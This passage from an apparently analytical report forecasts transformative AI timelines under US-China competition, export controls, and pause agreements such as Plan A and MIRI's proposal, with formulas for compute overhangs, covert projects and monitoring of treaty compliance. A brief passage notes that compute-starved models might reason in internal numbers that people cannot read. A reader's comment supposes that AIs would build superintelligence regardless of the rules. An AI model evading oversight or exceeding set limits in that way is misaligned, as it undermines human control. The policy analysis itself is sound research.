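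On 23 July, government testers reported a larger gap. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of exploiting browser flaws, the best American models took full control in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. A model can evidently be days behind at designing web pages and much further behind at hacking. AI research probably resembles the long hacking tasks more than web design, so the government tests are the better guide to the date of TAI.

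The lag in months also depends on the leader's speed. If the leader moves twice as fast, a follower at the same distance in capability is half as many months behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. In December 2025, the best American model on the index was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one, and Chinese models had until then lagged by an average of seven months. These are different comparisons, though many of the best open models are Chinese. Even so, part of the apparent catching up may come from faster American progress while the gap in capability stayed about the same.

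All these methods use a model's public release date. But developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and TAI will presumably exist inside a company before the public sees it. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one. For a forecast, the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months is reasonable and covers most of the government results.

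### Chips, export controls and secrecy

The US has about five times as much advanced compute as China, which has about 15% of the world's total, according to an older estimate by the AI Futures Project. Each country's compute is split among companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

A state-led race could therefore change China's position more than America's. If Beijing gathered two-thirds of the country's chips into one project, as in an AI Futures Project scenario, that project would have ten times as much compute as DeepSeek and at least as much as OpenAI. With Gan's exponent of one half, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. If Washington pooled American chips too, its project would have over seven times as much compute as the Chinese one. Transformative AI would arrive soonest if both countries pooled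 their chips, but a Chinese project might well frighten the US into following.

American export controls, by contrast, slow Chinese AI development. For years they have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers got around them partly by renting chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for large amounts of such overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. It also reports that Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship, in November, but the new rule may delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

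Suppose that each Moonshot release brings as much progress as before and only the interval doubles. The company then moves at half its old speed, and if the Americans keep theirs, its lag grows by six months a year. A lag of six months would become nine in about half a year. (Developers adapt, however. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says performs like models three or four times the size.)

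Limits on distillation, as well as chips, explain part of Z.AI's delay. Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and added that American firms help supply the training data.

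While the US is ahead, export controls and distillation safeguards don't directly delay the first arrival of transformative AI, because they push back China's date and not the American one. They could even bring first arrival forward slightly by freeing up compute for American companies. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of one Nvidia chip fell 7% within weeks. A longer lead might delay first arrival if American companies used it to slow down, but their spending plans give no sign of that. The controls may also matter less by 2028, when Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute, according to an estimate cited by CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

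Secrecy also slows the leaders. American companies hide their best algorithms from one another as well as from China, so several teams pay for the same experiments. The months they would save by pooling their research are a rough measure of the delay. Working separately has some benefit, since teams may try different ideas. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work.

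### What developers say about the pressure

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and later 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

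Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge no single company can risk slowing down alone. The economic models predict that a racing lab would take this view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the text.

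The statement is weak evidence of how much rivalry speeds up AI development. It gives no estimate, in months, of how much the companies would slow down if their competitors did too. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to use them. OpenAI's comment, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need to pace AI at "some point in the future". Executives also have a motive to blame competitors for a speed that suits their companies anyway. The word of the employees who signed deserves more weight than the executives' because they have no obvious gain from signing, though they are a small fraction of the companies' staff.

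US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the most powerful critic of slowing down, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank which quotes him, thinks it would be foolish not to test whether China is willing to pause. If Brookings is right that Beijing is not aiming for artificial general intelligence, Bessent may be wrong about China's reasons for carrying on, although China could still develop AI for commercial reasons, as the US does. For a forecaster, the remark matters mainly because it suggests that the administration sees Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, which makes a pause less likely.

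### Slowing American developers without China

The AI Futures Project took up the employees' request within about a week. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways in which the government could slow American companies on its own:

- a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers (70%, for example) and for published safety research (25%)
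- a rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if they finished training it at least, say, nine months earlier
- a limit on the risk that each company may run, with outside assessors to estimate it

The second option leaves 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research will improve capabilities as much as another 5% would. With 10% in Gan's formula, a takeoff that takes 18 months at full speed would take 28 months. The third option has a larger effect when AI speeds up research a lot, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one.

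Such rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to copy or steal. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely, longer than the measured lag of four to eight months. It also warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If the US raced to superhuman AI, China might soon have a copy, in which case slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a longer lead.

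The group thinks the US can gain "at most a year or so" by acting alone, unless China decides to slow down too. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

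## How much delay a halt in development produces

A one-year halt in AI development can delay transformative AI by much less than a year. Chip factories may keep running and researchers may keep having ideas during the halt, so developers may restart with more chips and better algorithms than they had when they stopped. The delay equals the length of the halt only if compute and algorithms both stay at the same level. If governments also dismantle chips, the delay can be longer than the halt.

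### A pause in research while compute grows

In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, growth in compute alone doubles the pace of research every 12 months, a monthly growth rate of γ = ln 2/12. If both countries stop capability research at the start of the takeoff but keep adding chips, they have four times the compute after a year. Research then restarts at twice its original pace, which offsets part of the delay from the pause.

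The technology still requires the same total amount of research, which is proportional to e^(18γ) − 1. After a pause of d months, research starts e^(γd) times faster, so the remaining time τ satisfies

e^(γd) × (e^(γτ) − 1) = e^(18γ) − 1

Solving for τ gives

τ(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Gan uses this formula to find how long a secret programme would need at a given point in a pause, but it applies equally to developers who restart openly.

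| Length of the pause | Takeoff period after the restart | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 60 months | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

If takeoff would otherwise have run from January 2028 to July 2029, a one-year pause at the start would delay TED-AI only until December 2029. The first month of a pause delays arrival by about 11 days, because developers skip the month in which they would have had the fewest chips. By the end of the second year, each further month of pause adds about three weeks of delay. Growth in compute can cancel at most 18 months of a pause, because the takeoff would have taken only 18 months. It therefore cancels a much smaller share of a long pause than of a short one.

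The result for a one-year pause changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 5.2 months |
| Takeoff at full speed takes 9 months | 8.1 months |
| Takeoff at full speed takes 36 months | 2.0 months |
| The pause starts 12 months into takeoff | 9.3 months |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold | 6.6 months |
| Compute does not grow during the pause | 12 months |
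| Compute does not grow, and half the chips are gone at the restart | 16.1 months |

A pause produces less delay when takeoff is slow, because most of the research then happens late, on chips that arrive during the pause or after it. Slow takeoffs are quite possible. Gan notes that the 90th percentiles of the AI Futures Project's forecasts of takeoff length run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. With a takeoff of 3.6 years, a one-year pause would delay TED-AI by only about six weeks. That figure assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for almost four years, which would be hard to sustain.

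The later a pause starts, the less work remains in which to make up the lost time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that the next milestone after a pause is always delayed by the full length of the pause, while later milestones are delayed by less. After a one-year pause at the start, a milestone originally due in month 3 arrives 10.6 months late, one due in month 15 arrives 6.1 months late, and TED-AI arrives 5.2 months late. An estimate of the delay from a pause must therefore specify the milestone.

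Gan's figure of fourfold annual growth in compute may be too high for the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, though Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Growth is a fixed input to the model, but it might slow during a pause because companies that cannot train better systems have less reason to buy chips. Customers would still want to use the existing systems, so growth would probably not stop without a rule against it.

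If the agreement does stop it, the developers restart exactly where they left off and the delay equals the length of the pause, provided chip production resumes at once. Closing factories, losing their staff or dismantling chips would add to the delay. Losing half the chips lengthens the takeoff after the restart from 18 months to 22.1, which is why the delay in the last row exceeds a year.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

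A government might leave research alone and limit only chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The slowdown they considered comes from companies' spending plans rather than a treaty, but the same reasoning applies to a legal limit.

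Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute for training, A is the quality of the algorithms, and E is the compute for experiments. In the second equation, β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ represents how much running more experiments helps.

The derivation has four steps. First, the growth rate of the time horizon equals the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by a factor s. The factor is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Second, if experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Third, if developers keep splitting compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as total research compute, so

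growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the factor s must also have been constant. This means the horizon is proportional to a fixed power of effective compute. If that continues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

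Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant factor on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, compute and time horizon lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, many of the horizons came from benchmark scores instead of direct tests, and the test covered only two families. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

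Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In the model, this slowdown means that AI able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If a horizon used to double every seven months and compute growth halves, each remaining doubling takes an extra seven months. A milestone two doublings away slips by 14 months, and one ten doublings away slips by almost six years. Horizons have recently been doubling in about half the time the forecast assumed, so AI will probably complete more of the doublings before any slowdown in 2028, and the delays should be shorter than the published ones.

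The proportional rule fails if compute stops growing altogether, because it implies that the time horizon would stop growing on the same day. Researchers would still have their existing chips and could still run experiments. The second equation allows for this. With constant E, algorithms keep improving at a declining rate. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and λ is one half, algorithmic progress would run at 59% of its old rate after one year and 42% after two.

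### How far algorithms depend on compute

The strongest assumption in this model is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so more or better researchers, whether human or AI, make no difference. As Whitfill and colleagues say, this rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Their forecast is valid only until such a takeoff begins.

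They relaxed the assumption in an appendix by adding human researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that at OpenAI, labour has a weight of about 0.67 in algorithmic progress and compute about 0.33. With these weights, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small only because OpenAI's staff was growing slowly, by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, labour, which has the larger weight, can grow much faster. METR estimates that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in autumn 2026, which suggests that the assumption may have begun to fail.

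In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, and Houlden hold compute constant from the moment AI fully automates AI research. Better software then provides more research labour, which produces still better software. They attribute half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, which they define broadly to include data and ways of using a finished model.

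Their Monte Carlo simulation depends on three uncertain inputs. The first is how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, which they put at a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is r, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit, which they put at between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

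They find a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. Both figures assume no new chips. In their equations, labour can partly substitute for compute, so faster thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments. If that substitution is harder than they assume, progress stalls sooner. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

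For a pause, the two models differ mainly on when a limit on chips works. Holding compute constant slows all AI progress before AI can do the research itself. Once it can, AI would probably still advance faster than it does today even with constant compute, by Davidson and Houlden's estimates.

Algorithms can depend on compute in another way, because some improvements are only useful in very large training runs. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary summary of the research, reports that 91% of measured gains, when extrapolated to the largest systems of 2025, come from two advances: the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If most gains are of this type, a cap on the size of training runs would also take away much of the benefit of new algorithms. Researchers could still discover them, though,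 and developers could apply them all when the cap ended.

The exception would be a new method that needs little compute. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks sudden leaps at far below the usual scale have been rare. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but the record comes from a period when companies could buy more chips. Under a hardware freeze, they would have a much stronger motive to look for methods that don't require more chips.

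### Stored compute and a faster takeoff

Compute that accumulates during a pause is called a compute overhang. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, limits software improvements from about 2030 but lets compute grow. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Davidson argues that the resulting overhang could become enormous, and compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

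The plan's background material has compute growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then far more slowly. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He combines it with the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast:

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of takeoff |
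|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5 × 5 = 25 times |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 600 times |

A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The multiplier is sensitive to the estimate of how much compute increases speed. If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, speed rises with compute to the power 0.7. With Gan's power of 0.5, ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the speed. A one-year takeoff would then be 10 times as fast in 2033, taking five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, taking just under four days.

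A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that compute is not the only bottleneck. If an experiment takes a week, no amount of compute will produce the result on the first day. To compress a year's work into a day, AI would have to get around practically every such wait at the first attempt. Another commenter pointed out that current systems learn difficult new skills only through retraining, which is much slower than generating ideas, so generating ideas a hundred times faster would help little if retraining took as long as before. These objections to the figure of 600 seem right, though the true figure is harder to estimate.

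Whether an overhang makes takeoff 10 or 25 times as fast hardly changes the date of transformative AI (TAI). Suppose that takeoff would have started in January 2030 and taken a year, but an agreement halts development until January 2033. With no overhang, TAI would arrive in January 2034. If takeoff is 10 times as fast, it arrives in early February 2033, and if takeoff is 25 times as fast, in mid-January 2033. In either case, the overhang shortens the three-year delay by almost a year. Takeoff 600 times as fast would shorten the delay by only two weeks more than takeoff 25 times as fast.

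The size of the multiplier matters more for safety, since two weeks gives people far less time to react than five. It could also affect how long the agreement lasts. Davidson worries that a country could finish a secret takeoff before anyone stopped it, and that fear of this would tempt others to go first.

He also describes a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff, but the plan's new data centres make one possible. In that world, a pause could bring TAI forward if compute grew faster under the agreement than in a race. Otherwise, racing developers would have had the same chips and could have used them sooner.

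Ideas, like chips, can accumulate during a pause. Under the plan, companies may still research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods almost immediately. In Gan's formula, these ideas reduce the research still to be done. If they removed a quarter of the total, a one-year pause with growing compute would delay TED-AI by three months instead of 5.2.

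### Freezing hardware or freezing software

Forethought proposes the opposite of the plan, with a ban on new chips and chip factories while capability rises slowly through better software. With less stored compute, a breakdown would lead to a slower takeoff, and governments would find it easier to stop again. Davidson also argues that this choice is easier to undo. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can add chips later, although that takes time. If they stockpile compute instead and that turns out to be the greater danger, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth vast sums, which few would agree to.

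The case for letting hardware grow is partly about safety. A developer with plenty of compute can reach a given capability with a large model that reasons in readable text, while one short of compute may have to use a smaller, more efficient model that reasons in internal numbers people cannot read. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback of his alternative, though he thinks people will have to learn to align such systems eventually.

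The other argument concerns cheating, because an algorithm can leak to a covert project and a data centre cannot. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives this as the reason for expanding compute while heavily restricting algorithmic progress. Davidson suggests better security, a preference for algorithms that only work at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except approved projects' chips, which would reduce leaks but not eliminate them.

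In the same post, the AI Futures Project lists variants of the plan that it would like someone to work out in detail. One mainly limits compute, and the project says this version would be "more enforceable". Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first but is unsure which route is safer.

Neither side calculates how the choice affects the arrival date, but the equations from Whitfill and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that compute was growing fourfold a year, that compute and algorithms contributed equally to progress, and that λ and β are both one half. A software freeze here means a year in which nobody improves algorithms but developers still train larger models on new chips.

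| What stops for one year | Delay when the freeze ends | Delay two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 6 months | 1 month |
| Hardware only | 7 months | 11 months |
| Both | 12 months | 12 months |

The two partial freezes look similar on the day they end. After a software freeze, researchers have four times as many chips for experiments and soon find most of the ideas the freeze delayed. After a hardware freeze, experiments remain a year behind schedule, and algorithms gradually fall behind too. A hardware freeze therefore delays distant milestones much more than a software freeze does.

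This comparison still assumes that AI does not do the research. If Davidson and Houlden are right about what happens once AI research is fully automated, a hardware freeze that begins at that point may delay TAI very little, because software could improve quickly on the chips already installed. To get most of the delay in the table's second row, governments would have to limit chips well before AI can replace the researchers. By the November 2026 forecasts, they have about a year to do so.

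## Pause proposals and how long an agreement could hold

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a coordinated pause. It describes year by year what the group thinks the United States and China should do. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the plan was still worth recommending to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

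### Plan A by date

| Year | With Plan A | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence | Development continues at full speed |
| 2030 | AI improves under limits that both countries share | Superintelligence |
| 2035 | Both countries stop at the level of top human experts | |
| 2040 | Development restarts and produces superintelligence | |

The agreement depends on controlling chips. The two governments track new chips from the few factories that can make them, find most of the chips already in use, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology is one or two years away. In the early 2030s both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, so companies keep releasing better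 models until the pause in 2035.

Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years but transformative AI (TAI) by much less. If TAI means AI at the level of top human experts (TED-AI), it arrives in 2035 under the plan. Without an agreement it would presumably arrive shortly before superintelligence, in 2029 or 2030, so the delay is five or six years. If TAI is defined by its effects on the economy, it arrives even earlier. In the scenario, GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, far faster than at any time in the industrial revolution. By that standard, TAI arrives three or four years after the agreement is signed.

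The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to align superintelligence by 2040. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 only to suit the story, and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs of the time advised it.

The start date is a bigger problem, because the deal in the scenario begins about a year before the Automated Coder arrives. In the group's November forecasts, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and the Automated Coder no later than that, so the right moment to begin may be now. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which could start sooner because it needs no treaty.

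### Stricter proposals

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the plan at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wants a longer delay. They suggested heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, which they think would delay transformative AI by 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. They would also accept Plan S, a shutdown that the AI Futures Project describes as an alternative, to gain more than 25 years. One of the plan's authors replied that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

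The 15-to-30-year figure is a guess with no published calculation behind it. It is plausible only if the limits on chips begin before AI can do AI research.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

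| Proposal | What it restricts | Intended delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Mainly algorithms, then all progress beyond top-expert level | Ten years for superintelligence |
| Compute-first variant | Mainly chips | 15–30 years |
| Plan S | All frontier development | Over 25 years |
| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | As long as necessary, potentially decades |

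The MIRI agreement has no planned end date. Governments might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

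They also warn that an agreement between only the US and China would delay transformative AI by just a couple of years, until the next country reached the frontier. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes nobody else can overtake the two. Both plans therefore aim to bring in other countries, and MIRI's relies on export controls, sanctions and possibly stronger measures against those that refuse.

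MIRI's proposed halt would begin before AI can automate AI research. Once an AI system can do that, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign an agreement.

### Covert projects

A covert project, meaning a secret programme that continues development in breach of an agreement, would have far fewer chips than the open projects. In one branch, Plan A assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group behind Plan A calculates that a country using hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

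Gan's equations give a similar figure. A takeoff that lasts 18 months with growing compute would last about 32 months with a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading developers had before the deal. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace, a project with a thirtieth of the compute moves at 1/√30, or about 18%, of the pace, and takeoff lasts about 14 years.

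This estimate is sensitive to the number of hidden chips. The group's 80% range for the share of the world's AI compute a country could divert is 0.1% to 1.4%. With six times as many chips as in the calculation above, research would be about 2.4 times as fast and the 14 years would shrink to six. Leaked algorithms would shorten the time further, but a large project might not stay secret that long. Considering all this, the group estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040.

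One reader doubted that covert projects were the main danger. The plan has millions of AIs working at the level of top human experts for years, and this reader expected them to produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of the rules. The authors replied that inspectors would monitor the AIs' work. If the reader is right, the pause in 2035 delays superintelligence by a few years at most, even if both governments comply.

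### Cheaper training

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much after n years as one of 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ does today. After eleven years, the largest legal run would roughly match a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations today, the size that Berg and Ho thought an American national project could reach.

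The same trend weakens the limit on unmonitored chips. After two and a half years, one chip could do what 16 did at the start. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for proposing a ban on research as well as large training runs.

Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of improvement at the average rate. A jump like that during a pause would give inspectors little warning. But if most algorithmic gains appear only in very large runs, as some evidence suggests, small clusters would benefit much less than the threefold trend implies.

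Alexander thinks cheaper training will make an agreement unworkable within a few decades. That leaves enough time for Plan A but perhaps not for a 30-year halt that allows research to continue.

### Political collapse

An agreement can also end because one side no longer wants it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. Russia suspended its participation 12 years later, in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the US left it in May 2018, after two years and four months.

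Plan A needs its agreement to survive for 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. New START lasted 12 years before Russia suspended its participation, while the Iran deal lasted about two years before the US withdrew. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits when a new American president abandoned it, so even good verification may not keep an agreement in place.

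Two treaties are too few to estimate the probability that a pause agreement would hold, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make an agreement more or less durable. Kokotajlo points out that a country's own AI is much more dangerous to it than its own warheads, which gives each side a reason to hold back even if the other does not. But chips that accumulate during a pause make a breach more tempting, whereas stored warheads do not become more powerful.

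Plan A puts the chance that the deal will have dissolved or become much weaker by 2040 at about 50%. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6% a year, which gives the agreement a 73% chance of surviving for five years and a 21% chance of surviving for 25. Anyone who expects a halt to last for decades therefore has to explain why it would be more stable than Plan A's estimate implies. Multiplying the 50% chance that the deal holds by the 5–20% chance that something like the plan happens at all gives a 2.5–10% chance of an agreement that lasts until 2040.

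### Why a six-month lag can mean twelve months

How tempting it is to cheat depends partly on how soon cheating pays off. In Gan's model of agreements, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a. It also picks up ideas from the leader, which close a fraction δ of the gap G each month. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −a − δG

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

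G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Solving for t gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the progress the follower gets from the leader's ideas divided by the progress it makes alone, both at the moment of the halt.

The lag is shorter. A follower that has been keeping pace with the leader moves at a speed of a + δG₀, so it covers the gap in G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

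catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u at about 3.9, this ratio is 2, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. About 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six, by the end of which it moves at only a fifth of its original speed.

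Nobody has measured this 80%. Gan calculated it as the contribution the leader would have to make for the AI Futures Project's judgement of 12 months to be right. The figure varies a lot with the lag, from 94% at four months to 58% at eight. All three figures are possible, given how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

### Why growing compute shortens the response time

Suppose both countries pause and the follower later starts advancing in secret. The leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. The gap between them has not changed during the pause, but their stocks of chips have. In Gan's model, growth in compute doubles the speed of the follower's own research, a, every 12 months, so u is half as large after one year and a quarter as large after two.

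With these values, the simple formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months. Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. The time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up only the follower's own research, not the flow of ideas from the leader.

A ten-month delay in detecting cheating would be acceptable at the start of the pause, when the catch-up time would be 12 months, but too long a year later. If the agreement also stopped the growth of compute, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months while the agreement lasted.

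### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Gan combines the catch-up time with a game in which each country decides whether to comply. In the example, each values its survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, which the two share equally if both comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting costs, each country gets one of four payoffs:

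| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Cheating pays 3.2 if the rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts, because racing is better for it than waiting (1.0 against 0.6), and the cheat gets only 1.0. Let q be the chance of getting caught in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

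2.5 ≥ (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0

This holds if q is at least 32%. A fairly poor monitoring system is enough, because a country that cheats has much more to lose than to gain. But at exactly 32%, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

If monitoring would expose a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of exposing it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m × w to be at least 0.383. If the catch-up time is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, and a shorter catch-up time requires a higher m.

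Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The agreement can therefore hold only if the catch-up time is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
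| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but both countries would rather race than accept it.

If they started racing at month 18.9, the leader would need only 8.3 more months to reach TED-AI, according to Gan's equation for a restart after a pause. It would get there at month 27 instead of month 18, so an agreement that held for over a year and a half would have delayed TED-AI by nine months.

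### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the monitoring cost is equally arbitrary. Small changes move the end of the agreement a long way:

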